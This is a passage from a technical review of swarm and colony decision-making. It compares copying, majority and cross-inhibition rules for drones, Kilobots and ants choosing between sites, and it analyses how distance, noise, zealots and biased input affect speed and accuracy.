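That last result makes sense if the majority rule mainly amplifies an existing lead. When two sites are almost equal in quality, chance decides much of the outcome for a copying group. By the formula for copying, if 60 of 100 agents start out backing the site of quality 1.0, the group still ends up on the site of quality 0.99 about 29% of the time. The majority rule tends to keep the 60% lead, which in this case favors the better site.

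### Errors in counting opinions

Copying one neighbour and counting every neighbour are the two ends of a scale. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making*, joined them in one model with a number α, the pooling error, which measures how badly an agent reads the opinions around it. Let x be the share of messages that support the better site. An agent that reconsiders adopts the better site with probability

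P(x) = ½ + ½(2x − 1)^α if x is above ½, and ½ − ½(1 − 2x)^α otherwise.

With α = 0, agents always join the majority. With α = 1, P(x) = x, which is equivalent to copying one random message. As α grows further, P(x) approaches ½ for almost any x, so agents choose between the sites almost at random. The share a of agents backing the better site changes at the rate P(x) − a.

The outcome depends on how α compares with Q, the worse site's quality divided by the better one's. If α is below Q, both consensus states are stable and the group can make a mistake. If α is between Q and 1/Q, the better site wins from any start with at least some support for it. If α is above 1/Q, the group stays split. For qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, solving the equation gives these thresholds:

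| Pooling error α | Outcome in a very large group |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact counting) | Better site wins if it starts above 41% |
| 0.5 | Better site wins if it starts above 39% |
| 0.65 | Better site wins if it starts above 29% |
| 0.7 to 1.43 (copying is 1) | Better site always wins |
| Above 1.43 | No consensus |

Agents that count more carefully can make the group less accurate. In simulations of 500 agents, careful counting also made the group faster. The safe range of α narrows as the options get closer in quality, and for qualities of 1.0 and 0.9 it runs only from 0.9 to 1.11. Copying stays within the safe range however close the options are.

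The simulations were a hard test for the careful counters because each run started with a random number of supporters for the better site, anywhere from none to all. In many runs, the better site therefore began far behind. If a group of 500 exact counters had started evenly split, support for the better site would rarely have fallen below 41%.

Reina and colleagues then gave each agent a fixed set of neighbours. Most of their networks were scale-free, in which most agents have few links and a small number have very many. When the least connected agents had two neighbours, groups on sparser networks chose correctly over a wider range of settings and took slightly longer. When the minimum was three neighbours, sparseness made much less difference.

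The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to the longer deliberation. Their equations also suggest a more specific reason, which is that a site's quality can outweigh the number of its supporters when each drone has few neighbours. One example is a single drone that backs the better site while all the others back the worse one, with every drone counting its messages exactly. A neighbour with two links hears the lone supporter and one rival, whose messages arrive in a ratio of 10 to 7, so it switches to the better site. A neighbour with ten links hears the lone supporter and nine rivals, a ratio of 10 to 63, and keeps its opinion. A lone supporter of the worse site cannot win over even the neighbour with two links, because the ratio there is 7 to 10 against it.

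On rings, where each agent hears only its nearest neighbours on either side, the trade-off seemed to disappear. Sparse rings were both quick and accurate, and more accurate than the equations predicted. The equations assume that agents mix well, but agents on a ring mix very little. Like-minded agents form blocks, and an agent at the border between two blocks hears equally many neighbours from each. Agents that favour the better option advertise at a higher rate, which breaks the tie, so their block can grow. Rewiring a ring at random, while leaving every agent with six neighbours, moved the results back towards the equations' predictions. Drones that mix freely in a hub probably could not rely on this effect.

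### What copying guarantees

For copying, the network has much less influence on accuracy. Ganesh, Hauert and Valla (2025), in *Consensus in the weighted voter model with noise-free and noisy observations*, proved that the formula for the chance that k supporters convert a group of N holds on any connected network in which all agents have the same number of neighbours. The formula was already known from older work on how a fitter mutant takes over a population. It also gives a simple limit on the probability of error when agents measure quality exactly:

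P(error) ≤ (qb/qa)^k,

where k is the number of agents that initially back the better site. The size of the group does not appear. The 97% success rate of ten supporters among 200 drones, for qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, therefore holds among 200,000 as well. If the number of neighbours varies, a similar but weaker limit holds as long as the variation is small compared with the difference in quality.

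Their second theorem limits the average time to consensus. If every agent can hear every other, it is at most

2(1 + ln N) / (qa/qb − 1),

measured in units of the average advertising time for the better site. Without a difference in quality, the time would grow in proportion to N. With one, it grows only with the logarithm of N, so a larger group can be much more accurate for a small cost in time. Take qualities of 1.0 and 0.95 and an even start. A group of 100 chooses wrongly about 7% of the time and a group of 200 about 0.6% of the time, while the limit on the average time rises by only 12%.

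The limit on decision time is longer on sparser networks, especially if only a few links connect one large part of the group to the rest. Ganesh and colleagues confirmed in simulations of 100 agents that having fewer links slows a group whose agents copy each other, without changing its accuracy. Adding a delay for measuring a site had the same effect, even when the delay was five times the average advertising time. The delay was the same for both options, but it would differ if one site were further away.

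Their simulations also show that faster runs can be less accurate than slower ones even when every run follows the same rule. With site qualities of 1.0 and 0.9 and only a few initial supporters of the better site, runs that ended on the worse site finished quickly, while runs that ended on the better site took much longer because its supporters had to convert most of the group.

An agent's estimate of its site's quality determines how long it advertises, so when measurements are noisy, a lone supporter that underestimates its site may give up its opinion before it has recruited anyone. Ganesh and colleagues treated the supporters of the better site as a family tree, in which recruiting is a birth and changing opinion is a death. If the family dies out, the group settles on the worse site. They proved how to calculate the chance that the family tree dies out, and that more noise raises it.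 It is a conjecture that the family tree describes a large group correctly, though simulations with 100 agents matched it closely.

Noise has a moderate effect. Suppose that drones always misjudge the better site by half, as often too low as too high, and that the worse site has an average estimate of 0.7. Solving the equation shows that a lone supporter of the better site wins over a very large group about 25% of the time, compared with 30% without noise. Ten supporters fail about 6% of the time instead of 3%. This is consistent with the earlier simulations in which noise made no difference, because those groups started with many supporters of each site.

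This suggests that a group can improve its accuracy by gathering more independent information before feedback dominates. In the simulated ant colonies of Masuda and colleagues, a larger share of scouts made decisions both faster and more accurate, although the trade-off returned in some settings with a small quorum. Stroeymeyt and colleagues studied real colonies that could spend time exploring nests before they needed to move, and concluded that gathering information early can improve speed, accuracy and cohesion.

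A group without such a head start has to decide how long to explore. Raoufi, Hamann and Romanczuk (2022), in *Speed-vs-Accuracy Tradeoff in Collective Estimation*, simulated agents that first wandered independently and then pooled their measurements. The agents estimated an average over an area instead of choosing among options, but they faced a similar tradeoff. The best time to stop exploring depended on the environment, so a designer could not set it in advance. Each agent therefore tracked the midpoint between the lowest and highest values it had seen and started pooling once that midpoint stopped changing.

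### Agreement as a sequential test

The mathematics of copying is close to that of a standard statistical procedure, the sequential test. Imagine one observer in an evenly split hub who hears one message at a time. The observer knows that messages for the better site are more frequent, in a ratio of qa to qb, but not which site is the better one. In a sequential test, the observer keeps a running count and stops as soon as one site leads by m messages. The probability of error is

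e = 1 / (1 + (qa/qb)^m),

and the average number of messages needed is m(1 − 2e)(qa + qb)/(qa − qb). Statisticians proved in the 1940s that no procedure with the same error rate needs fewer observations on average.

| Qualities | Lead required | Error | Average messages | Average quality obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 5 | 14% | 20 | 0.957 |
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 10 | 2.7% | 54 | 0.992 |
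| 1.0 and 0.7 | 20 | 0.08% | 113 | 0.9998 |
| 1.0 and 0.95 | 5 | 44% | 25 | 0.978 |
| 1.0 and 0.95 | 10 | 37% | 98 | 0.981 |
| 1.0 and 0.95 | 20 | 26% | 368 | 0.987 |

In a copying group choosing between sites with qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, each drone that changes sides moves to the better site with probability 10/17, and the process ends when all the drones favour the same site. An evenly split group of N drones therefore behaves like a sequential test with a required lead of N/2. A group of ten is 86% accurate, as the table's first row shows. Larger groups need many more changes of side, but many drones change at about the same time, so decision time grows slowly with group size.

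Under the majority rule, the comparison no longer holds. Which way the next agent switches depends heavily on which side is ahead, so once the lead is large enough, later switches provide little information about quality. In effect, the group stops its test early, however large N is.

### Speed against value

Sequential testing minimises decision time for a given error rate, which is the right aim if all errors are equally bad. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* argues that this aim suits laboratory tasks that reward only correct choices, but does not suit many decisions in nature, such as nest choice, where what matters is the value of the chosen option. In those decisions, a chooser should trade speed against value instead of accuracy.

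In the table, when the qualities are 1.0 and 0.7, raising the required lead from 5 to 10 takes 34 more messages and adds 0.035 to the average quality obtained. When they are 1.0 and 0.95, raising it from 5 to 20 takes 343 more messages and adds only 0.009. A group that pursues accuracy therefore spends the most time when choosing the worse option would lose the least quality. The same is true of copying, where the limit on the average time for 200 drones is about eight times as long for qualities of 1.0 and 0.95 as for 1.0 and 0.7.

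Someone who cares about value should choose quickly when the options are close in value. They should also choose faster when all the options are good, since waiting to find the slightly better one takes time and gains little. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* (2018) reports empirical evidence for a trade-off between speed and value. Quick choices matter most when options may spoil or rivals may take them.

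One reply is that seeking accuracy can also yield high value if the chooser sets the stopping point well. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalysed data on people who judged evidence from more than one sense, and found that these people balanced speed and accuracy well enough to earn close to the highest possible reward per unit of time. On this view, the sequential test is still the right mechanism, and value determines how large a lead one option needs before the chooser stops.

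The reply works well when every correct choice earns the same reward. It is weaker for a group choosing a home, because the best stopping point then depends on the difference in quality, which no agent knows at the start. The reply is still right that accuracy figures are useful, because with two options the average quality lost is the probability of error times the difference in quality. A 7% error rate means an average loss of 0.021 when the sites have qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, and 0.0035 when the qualities are 1.0 and 0.95. With qualities of 1.0 and 0.99, even a group that always chose wrongly would lose only 0.01, so the faster majority rule is the sensible choice unless speed hardly matters.

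## How does distance give nearby options an advantage?

When both sites were 250 metres from the hub, a group chose the worse one only through chance or a bad start. In the original drone example, the worse site (quality 0.7) is 150 metres from the hub and the better one (1.0) is 350 metres away. This difference in distance biases every run toward the worse site, and adding more drones does not average out the bias.

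Distance favours nearby sites in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Agents find near sites sooner, and supporters of a near site spend more of their time in the hub. Agents travelling to a far site may also pass through a near one, where others can mistake them for its supporters.

### Finding the near site first

If each drone leaves the hub in a random direction and flies straight, about 2.3 times as many will reach a site at 150 metres as an equally wide site at 350 metres, because the nearer site fills that much more of the horizon. The round trip is also shorter, taking at least 18 seconds for the near site and 42 seconds for the far one, so for 24 seconds the hub can receive reports only about the near site.

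Real searchers turn and wander, which makes distant sites harder still to find. The simulations in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* used this formula for the rate at which uncommitted agents discover a site and adopt it:

discovery rate = q · μ · e^(−ξd) / d

Here q is the site's quality and d its distance in metres. The researchers estimated the constants μ and ξ at about 0.12 and 0.24 from preliminary runs. Dividing by d has the same effect as the shrinking horizon, and the exponential lowers the rate further for distant sites. Cody and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to fifty simulated searches by their drones.

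In one test of the design pattern, the near site was 1.5 metres away with quality 0.7, and the far site was 2.5 metres away with quality 1.0. Distance alone makes agents 2.1 times as likely to discover the near site as the far one. Agents are less likely to adopt a lower-quality site they find, which reduces the near site's advantage to about 1.5 times.

Despite an advantage of that size for the near site, the equations predicted that the group would converge on the far site, and the results of the 2015 simulations with 500 agents clustered around that prediction. When the two sites had equal quality, the group tended to choose the nearer one.

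Cai and Lynch (2022) point out in *A Geometry-Sensitive Quorum Sensing Algorithm for the Best-of-N Site Selection Problem* that in the usual models of ant colonies, an ant that has finished exploring is equally likely to end up at any candidate nest. These models therefore can't show a near nest getting a head start.

### Being heard more often

The 2015 simulations also deliberately limited the effect of travel time. Each agent stayed away from the hub for a random period that averaged 1,000 seconds, whichever site it supported, although round trips to the near and far sites took only about 300 and 500 seconds. Supporters of the near site therefore returned no more often than supporters of the far site. The researchers attributed the remaining bias mainly to quicker discovery of the near site and called the effect of travel time negligible.

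Most agents would simply go home when they had finished. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what follows. Each supporter of site i stays in the hub for a time T, then makes a round trip that takes tᵢ, and repeats. In the hub it advertises at a rate proportional to the site's quality, qᵢ. Averaged over the whole cycle, it advertises at the rate

qᵢ · T / (T + tᵢ).

When most of the group is still uncommitted and drones join whichever site they hear about, the site whose supporters advertise at the higher rate gains followers faster. With a stay of 10 seconds, a supporter of the near site advertises at a rate of 0.7 × 10/28 = 0.25 and a supporter of the far site at 1.0 × 10/52 = 0.19, so the worse site gains followers faster. With a stay of 60 seconds, the rates are 0.54 and 0.59, so the better site gains them faster.

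The crossover comes from setting the two rates equal. As before, a marks the better site, here the far one, and b the worse. Site b is ahead when

qb / (T + tb) > qa / (T + ta),

which rearranges to

T < (qb·ta − qa·tb) / (qa − qb).

For the drones this is (0.7 × 42 − 1.0 × 18) / 0.3 = 38 seconds. If drones stay in the hub for less than 38 seconds at a time, the near site gains recruits faster even though it is worse.

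If qb/qa is no greater than tb/ta, the threshold is zero or negative and the better site is ahead however short the stay. For the drones tb/ta is 18/42, so a near site with a quality of 0.43 or less never gets ahead of a far site of quality 1.0. Above 0.43, the threshold rises quickly with the near site's quality. The table gives the threshold for a near site at 150 metres and a far site of quality 1.0.

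| Quality of the near site | Far site at 250 m | Far site at 350 m | Far site at 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Far site always ahead | 6 s | 24 s |
| 0.7 | 10 s | 38 s | 80 s |
| 0.8 | 30 s | 78 s | 150 s |
| 0.9 | 90 s | 198 s | 360 s |
| 0.95 | 210 s | 438 s | 780 s |

The largest values are in the bottom row, where choosing the worse site loses the least quality. The most worrying cases are probably in the middle, such as a near site of quality 0.8 against a perfect site at 500 metres, where the group loses 0.2 unless its drones stay for two and a half minutes at a time. The threshold also scales with travel time, so drones flying at half the speed need to stay twice as long.

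In the original decision model that Cody and colleagues tested, the probability of leaving the hub was nine times the inverse of the average round trip, so the average stay was a ninth of the average trip. For sites at 150 and 350 metres, with an average trip of 30 seconds, that is a little over 3 seconds. A supporter of the near site would then advertise almost 50% more than a supporter of the far site. Unlike in the 2015 simulations, drones in this model also returned after the actual travel time to their site. The model chose correctly in fewer than 7% of the difficult decisions. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the number of sites and the distances, so the comparison suggests that travel time matters a great deal but does not prove it.

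The 38 seconds apply only when sites compete for uncommitted drones. Suppose instead that every drone already has an opinion and copies one neighbour at the end of each stay. Supporters of the near site are heard more often, but they also reconsider more often in exactly the same proportion, so the two effects cancel and only the difference in quality matters. Travel time therefore does not bias this simple form of copying, though a near site can still benefit from being discovered earlier. Under the majority rule, a drone joins the camp it hears from most, which may be the smaller one if its members spend more time at home.

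### How a lead grows

The near site's advantages in discovery and travel time reinforce each other. By the horizon argument, and allowing for quality, drones adopt the near and far sites in a ratio of about 5 to 3. If five drones back the near site and three the far site, with the rest uncommitted and a hub stay of 10 seconds, the rates of 0.25 and 0.19 mean that the near site's support grows 1.3 times as fast relative to its size. When the far site has 6 supporters, the near site has 12. When the far site has 24, the near site has about 75, and half of the 200 drones are committed.

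A longer stay removes the near site's growth advantage but not its head start. With a stay of 60 seconds, support for the far site grows slightly faster, but recruitment alone would still leave about 111 drones supporting the near site and 89 the far site once every drone had chosen one. If the drones then followed the majority in the hub, the near site would win.

Cross-inhibition gives the far site a better chance in that situation, because quality affects both recruitment and inhibition. When both sites were equally distant, the balance point between the two outcomes had 33% of the committed drones on the better site. Travel time multiplies the ratio of supporters at that point by (T + ta)/(T + tb). With a stay of 60 seconds, the balance point moves to 39%, still below the far site's share of about 45% (89 of 200). With a stay of 10 seconds, it moves to 48%, well above the far site's share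 of about 24% (24 supporters against 75).

A better site discovered at this stage is at an even greater disadvantage. The first drone to return from it has to advertise among dozens of rivals, any of which can inhibit it. A quorum rule can then settle the decision. At 75 supporters to 24, about 80% of the messages in the hub favour the near site, so the probability that 15 messages in a row favour it is about 4%. A run of 15 for the far site practically never occurs. In the simulations of Cody and colleagues, a drone that detected a quorum stayed in the hub and committed every deliberating drone it met, so one such run could be enough to start the move. In difficult decisions, groups that used the original model quickly picked a poor site nearby even after some members had discovered the best one.

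### Passing through one site on the way to another

Under some quorum rules, an agent estimates support for a site from the number of other agents there, whatever their opinions. This works well if only the site's supporters are present, but a site on the way to a better one also contains agents passing through, and their presence inflates its apparent support.

Suppose the near site is 50 metres across and lies on the straight line from the hub to the far site. Each supporter of the far site crosses the near site twice per trip, spending a total of 6 seconds over it. If a full cycle takes 52 seconds, including a 10-second stay at the hub, and 100 drones support the far site, then on average 11 or 12 of them are over the near site. A rule that treated ten drones in one place as a quorum would therefore choose the near site even if no drone supported it. The problem gets worse as the far site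 gains support, because more drones cross the near site.

In Cai and Lynch's 2022 simulations, agents commuting to a good nest often helped to complete a quorum at a poor nest on the way, and the task was harder than when the poor nest lay in the opposite direction. Cody and colleagues' drones avoided this error because they exchanged opinions only in the hub and each message named the site its sender backed.

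Rock ants judge a quorum by how often they meet other ants in a nest, so they could in principle make the same mistake, but they mostly don't. In an experiment that Cai and Lynch used as their benchmark, 88% of colonies chose a good nest 255 centimetres from their old home over a poor one 30 centimetres away. This result reflects the combined effect of a head start, shorter trips and through traffic, so we can't tell from it which of these the ants overcame or how.

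### When the pull of nearness helps

If the nearest option is also the best, the same effects are useful. Agents then get to the right answer sooner.

The clearest cases are choices between paths of different length. Suppose two routes have round trips of 18 and 42 seconds but are otherwise equal, and robots stay 10 seconds at the meeting point. If the group is evenly split, 65% of the robots at the meeting point will have come by the short route. If robots join the majority there, the group will drift towards the short route whenever more than 35% of it starts on that route.

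Valentini and colleagues describe several experiments of this type in their 2017 survey. In one, published in 2016, ten robots moved between two areas of a 4.5 by 3.5 metre arena joined by a short path and a long one. In another, from 2013, small robots had to cross a maze with seven possible routes of 86 to 178 centimetres. The angles of the maze's corners could also favour a route, regardless of its length, because robots at a fork tended to take the branch that required the smallest turn.

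Ant colonies also consistently choose the closer of two equally good nests. This seems sensible, since a shorter move exposes the colony for less time. But Valentini notes that a honeybee swarm that settles very close to its old nest may end up in conflict with the colony it left. Still, if a designer removed every effect of distance, the group would need another way to favor the shorter trip when the options are equally good.

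### Large sites and common features

An option's size, as well as its distance, can make it easy to find. In *Self-Organized Discrimination of Resources*, Campo, Garnier and colleagues (2011) put a group of small wheeled robots in a round arena with two discs on the floor. The right choice was the smaller disc, which was just large enough to hold the whole group. The robots came across the larger disc more often.

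The robots sent no messages and could not measure a disc. Each one wandered on the disc it had found and counted how often it bumped into others. The more collisions it had, the less likely it was to leave. Early in the one-hour runs more robots were on the large disc, but they were spread thinly and soon left. On the smaller disc they bumped into one another often and stayed, which made it more crowded still. Every run ended with the group on the correct disc.

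The bias was harder to undo once the group had gathered in the wrong place. When Campo and colleagues offered ten robots only the oversized disc and added the right-sized one five minutes later, the robots moved to the new disc. In simulations of larger groups in proportionally larger arenas, however, the time this took grew exponentially with the number of robots, partly because a robot that left the large disc was likely to wander straight back onto it.

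Large size can also put a site at a disadvantage. Agents on a large site are further apart and notice one another less, so a group that relies on meetings to detect a quorum may be slow to recognise support for the site, even if it is the better one. Whether size helps or hurts overall therefore depends on whether agents have more difficulty finding sites or counting supporters.

Abundance gives an option an advantage much as quick discovery does. Suppose the robots of Zakir and colleagues are on a floor that is 70% blue, and in 10% of updates they take their opinion from the tile beneath them instead of from a neighbour. These readings push 7 updates in every 100 towards blue and 3 towards red, regardless of how good red is or how many robots support it.

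Unlike the head start of a near site, this push continues for as long as the robots keep sampling the floor. Travel time does not affect it, so it isolates the part of environmental bias that comes from discovery. When the task is to find the most common colour, as in many earlier experiments, the bias is necessarily positive because robots sense the better option most often. Zakir and colleagues also showed that the same terms in the equations describe stubborn robots that favour one option and messages that an attacker has altered, so a solution to one of these problems may also work for the others.

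### What happens without a hub

Nearly everything so far assumes that agents talk only in the hub, where supporters of different options mix. The design pattern enforced this rule because its equations require good mixing. In *Effects of Spatiality on Value-Sensitive Decisions Made by Robot Swarms*, Reina, Bose and Trianni (2018) used 150 Kilobots with no safeguard to ensure mixing, so the robots' spread in space could affect their decisions.

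Two stationary robots marked the options and broadcast their identity and quality. The group was supposed to choose the better option only if its quality was above 1.5, and otherwise to hold back. DiODe's *News 2015–16*, a page from the research project behind the study, describes a run in which both options had quality 5 and the Kilobots settled on one of them. Across the experiments, the robots matched the honeybee-inspired equations in some respects but differed in others, both in the numbers and in the kind of behaviour. The researchers attributed these differences to the constraints of space.

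The equations for value-sensitivity suggest one way this could happen. Breaking a tie between two good options depends on frequent meetings between rival supporters. If each camp stays around its own option, these meetings become rare, which has the same effect as weaker inhibition. In the model by Pais and colleagues, described earlier, a swarm with an inhibition rate of 2 can choose between two equal sites once their value is above about 2.7. If separation halves the number of meetings between rivals and changes nothing else, the sites need a value of about 4.4. A well-mixed group would therefore choose between two sites of value 3, while the separated group would stay split.

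An option near the agents' starting point would probably also benefit from poor mixing, because uncommitted agents would meet its supporters first and might meet few others.

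## Which works better when the surroundings favour the worse option, copying or inhibition?

When the surroundings favour the worse option, a copying group tends towards deadlock, with two camps of similar size. A cross-inhibition group usually reaches agreement, and quickly, but it may get stuck on the worse option. The better rule therefore depends on whether the group loses more by choosing the worse option or by not choosing at all.

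The fullest comparison comes from the Kilobot study on red and blue tiles. Its preprint, *Bio-inspired decision making in swarms under biases from stubborn robots, corrupted communication* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025), listed accuracy among the advantages of cross-inhibition. Zakir and colleagues dropped accuracy from that list in the journal version, published in August 2026, but kept speed, cohesion, robustness and scalability. The equations and simulations are nearly the same in both versions, and they support the more cautious claim.

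### One model for three disturbances

Each time an agent updates its opinion, it uses a non-social source with probability η and otherwise hears from a random neighbour. The non-social source favours the better option with probability ηa and the worse one with probability ηb = 1 − ηa. The bias is negative when ηa is below 0.5.

Three different problems fit this description. If η = 0.1 and ηa = 0.3, for example, ten members of a group of 100 could be zealots, three for the better option and seven for the worse. Alternatively, an attacker could be altering one message in ten and making seven of every ten altered messages favour the worse option. The third case is the floor with 70% blue tiles described earlier.

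The equivalence holds for the average behaviour of a large, well-mixed group. Zakir and colleagues warn that it may hide differences that matter in small groups or groups spread out in space. A zealot, for example, stands in one place and repeatedly influences the same few neighbours, whereas altered messages can turn up anywhere. The study's robot simulations and experiments all used tiles, so the comparison for zealots and altered messages rests on the equations and on earlier, separate studies.

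### How copying slides into deadlock

For direct-switch, the model adds one term to the earlier equation:

da/dt = (1 − η)(qa − qb)ab + η(ηa·b − ηb·a), with b = 1 − a.

Two processes change the better option's share. Meetings between the two camps raise it because of the difference in quality, and the non-social source shifts it regardless of quality. When the options are similar, the effect of meetings is weak. With qualities of 1.0 and 0.92, an even split and η = 0.1, meetings add 0.018 per time unit to the better option's share. A source with ηa = 0.3 removes 0.020, so the worse option ends up slightly ahead.

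The critical bias is the value of ηa at which the two effects cancel and the group settles at an exact tie. Setting a to one half in the equation gives

critical ηa = ½ − (1 − η)(qa − qb) / (4η).

Above this value the better option has the majority in the long run, and below it the worse one does. Close to it, the group is in deadlock. If the formula gives a negative number, no amount of bias can put the worse option ahead. This happens when η is below about 0.04 for qualities of 1.0 and 0.92, and below about 0.13 for qualities of 1.0 and 0.7.

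Zakir and colleagues report a tie at ηa of about 0.25 for a quality ratio of 0.92. The corresponding η is 0.05 in the preprint but 0.1 in the journal article. The basic formula gives a tie at 0.12 for η = 0.05 and 0.32 for η = 0.1, so the journal's value fits better. With either value, a copying group choosing between fairly similar options can lose its majority when agents use non-social information only once in ten or twenty updates.

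Copying can also fail when the surroundings favour the better option. In the researchers' first scenario, the better option was also the more common colour, but they report that direct-switch held a stable majority only when η was at most about 0.05 at a ratio of 0.92, and at most about 0.1 at a ratio of 0.82.

With any non-social input, however small, the direct-switch equation has a single stable state, so the group's starting split does not affect its long-run split. A copying group that begins with 90% on the worse option eventually reaches the same split as one that begins with 90% on the better option.

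### What cross-inhibition does with the same input

The cross-inhibition equations gain a similar term:

da/dt = (1 − η)a(qa·u − qb·b) + η(ηa·u − ηb·a)

db/dt = (1 − η)b(qb·u − qa·a) + η(ηb·u − ηa·b)

with u = 1 − a − b. In this version, which the researchers call type-1, a committed agent that receives rival information from the non-social source becomes uncommitted, just as it would after hearing a rival. In type-2 it adopts the rival opinion straight away.

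The table compares the two rules for η = 0.1 and ηa = 0.3, with the better option at quality 1.0. The figures come from solving the basic equations for a very large group, using type-1 cross-inhibition.

| Quality of the worse option | Direct-switch: final support for the better option | Cross-inhibition: possible final majorities | Where cross-inhibition goes from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
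| 0.92 | 48% | 91% for the better or 96% for the worse | The worse option |
| 0.82 | 66% | 91% for the better or 96% for the worse | The better option |
| 0.66 | 80% | 91% for the better or 95% for the worse | The better option |

Cross-inhibition gives a large majority in every row. Which option wins that majority depends on where the group starts, and the bias shifts the balance point between the two outcomes. For qualities of 1.0 and 0.92, the balance point without non-social input is 46% of committed agents on the better option. With the input in the table, it rises to 53%, so a group that starts evenly split moves towards the worse option.

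Cross-inhibition also deadlocks when there is too much non-social input. Zakir and colleagues put the limit at η of about 0.4 for type-1 and about 0.17 for type-2, whatever the qualities or the bias. The type-1 limit is easy to derive for two options of quality 1.0 and an unbiased source. At an even split, a third of the group backs each option and a third is uncommitted. Inhibition and recruitment make a small lead grow at a rate of (1 − η)/3, while non-social updates shrink it at a rate of η/2. The two rates are equal at η = 0.4.

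This matches the 40% limit that Reina and colleagues found for zealots. Their robots became unstable at a lower level, η = 0.3, probably because in a group of 100, chance alone can turn a weak majority into a minority. Type-2 has a lower limit because each non-social switch moves a supporter directly from one camp to the other, which narrows the gap by two agents instead of one.

### When non-social input removes the worse outcome

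Some non-social input can make cross-inhibition more accurate, as balanced groups of zealots did, because it can free a group that is locked in to the worse option. It keeps producing supporters of the better option, even when few remain. It also keeps making supporters of the worse option uncommitted, so the better option's supporters have agents to recruit. Because the better option's supporters recruit and inhibit more strongly, they need to reach only a modest number before they can keep growing without further non-social input.

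In the equations, with qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, an unbiased source (ηa = 0.5) and no non-social input (η = 0), the worse option can hold 100% of the group, and the balance point has 22% of all agents on the better option. At η = 0.1, the worse option can hold at most 91%, and the balance point has 20% on the better one. At η of about 0.2, the stable state favouring the worse option meets the balance point, with roughly 66% on the worse option and 9% on the better, and both disappear. This leaves only the consensus on the better option, which still has about 86% of the group. Zakir and colleagues stress that this differs from noise moving the group out of a bad state by chance, because the bad state no longer exists. Beyond this point, more non-social input only makes the majority smaller.

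Their clearest robot evidence for this effect comes from the positive-bias scenario, in which the better colour was also the more common one. Under negative bias the effect can reverse. If ηa is 0.3 and the qualities are still 1.0 and 0.7, the stable state on the better option disappears from the equations at η of about 0.25, while the one on the worse option remains. Smaller amounts of such input do not help either, because they move the balance point against the better option.

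This is a problem for the researchers' suggestion that future robots could stay close to the point where the worse state disappears by adjusting how much non-social information they use. The robots would need to know which way the source is biased. In the distance problem they do not know this, and the source probably favours the worse option.

### What the accuracy figures count

The researchers ran 100 stochastic simulations of 100 agents for each combination of η, ηa and quality ratio. Their measure of accuracy requires a 75% majority for the better option. By that measure, direct-switch beat cross-inhibition in one region, where η was low, the bias was negative and the quality difference was large enough to make the choice easy. Cohesion there was relatively low.

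Copying groups can score well by occasionally drifting over the 75% quorum, as described earlier. In the middle row of the table, where the qualities are 1.0 and 0.82, a copying group settles around 66% support for the better option. In a group of 100, by a standard approximation, chance moves that figure up and down by about 12 percentage points. Support is very unlikely to fall to 25%, the point at which the worse option would reach the quorum. Given enough time, nearly every run would therefore reach the quorum for the better option, although the group would spend less than a quarter of its time there.

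In a group of 1,000, the swings would shrink to about 4 points, and the group would be above 75% only about 1% of the time under the same rule and settings. The accuracy score could then drop sharply even though the group's average behaviour had not changed. A rule that relies on chance to reach its quorum is a poor choice for a group that has to act on the decision. It might still suit agents that detect the quorum themselves and move at once, since they need only a momentary majority.

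The average decision times also make direct-switch look faster than it was, because they exclude runs that did not reach the quorum within the time limit. Cross-inhibition was still faster in most settings, and the gap was especially large under negative bias. Changing how long agents stayed uncommitted had little effect on this gap.

In the comparisons, cohesion was the difference in size between the two camps divided by group size. A 75 to 25 split therefore scores 0.5 rather than 0.75, so moderate majorities look weaker than they would if measured by their share of the group.

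### Which failure costs more?

When the options are close in quality, lock-in usually does less harm than deadlock. A group that unites on a site of quality 0.92 loses 0.08 compared with the best site, while a deadlocked group gets no site at all. When the options are far apart, lock-in does more harm and deadlock is less likely. In the table's last row, direct-switch gets 80% of the group onto the better option from any start. Cross-inhibition brings the group to the better option from an even start, but a group that starts badly can stay on a site that is worse by 0.34.

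Zakir and colleagues recommend cross-inhibition for robots that must act quickly without supervision, such as a group deciding which chemical spill to contain first. They see some value in copying (direct-switch) when the robots report to a human operator, who can infer from a narrow majority that the choice is hard. They also compare the two methods' failures to cyberattacks. Someone who alters messages can stall a copying group, as in a denial-of-service attack, and can steer a cross-inhibition group to the wrong option, as in a fake grassroots campaign.

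### The robot runs

The researchers first simulated 100 Kilobots on a tiled floor of 800 cells, with 50 runs of 110 minutes per setting. The results closely matched a more detailed set of equations that includes the time robots spend exploring and advertising. The basic equations matched the pattern but not the exact numbers.

The physical experiments used 50 Kilobots on a floor one metre square, with 25 robots starting on each colour. Zakir and colleagues tested eight conditions, combining two rules, quality ratios of 0.92 and 0.66, and ηa of 0.3 and 0.5, and ran each condition three times. A run stopped when 70% of the robots had backed one colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. In the cross-inhibition runs, all the robots used the harder type-2 variant. The results matched the trends in the simulations, apart from small deviations near full consensus, which the researchers attributed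 to robots getting stuck at the walls.

Three runs per condition are too few to estimate accuracy, and the time limit weakens the evidence for deadlock. A robot explored for about 100 seconds and then advertised for up to 40 seconds on average, so it updated its opinion only eight or nine times in 20 minutes. With η = 0.1, it took a non-social reading less than once per run on average. Based on the published timings, a copying group with a quality ratio of 0.92 would get from 50% to only about 68% in 20 minutes, even without any non-social input. A near-even split at the end of such a run may be a deadlock or a slow decision that ran out of time.

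The runs at a ratio of 0.66 do not have this problem, since an undisturbed copying group would be close to consensus by then. The longer simulations are much better evidence for the deadlock at 0.92. The physical runs show that cross-inhibition still produces quick, large majorities when robots move badly and lose messages.

### Larger groups and more options

In 250 simulations for each group size, with a quality ratio of 0.82, an even start and no non-social input, larger groups using cross-inhibition chose the worse option less often. In that setting an even split leads to the better option, and a larger group is less likely to cross the balance point by chance. Under negative bias, larger groups may do worse. In the table's first row, an even split leads to the worse option, so a larger group would choose that option more reliably because chance affects it less.

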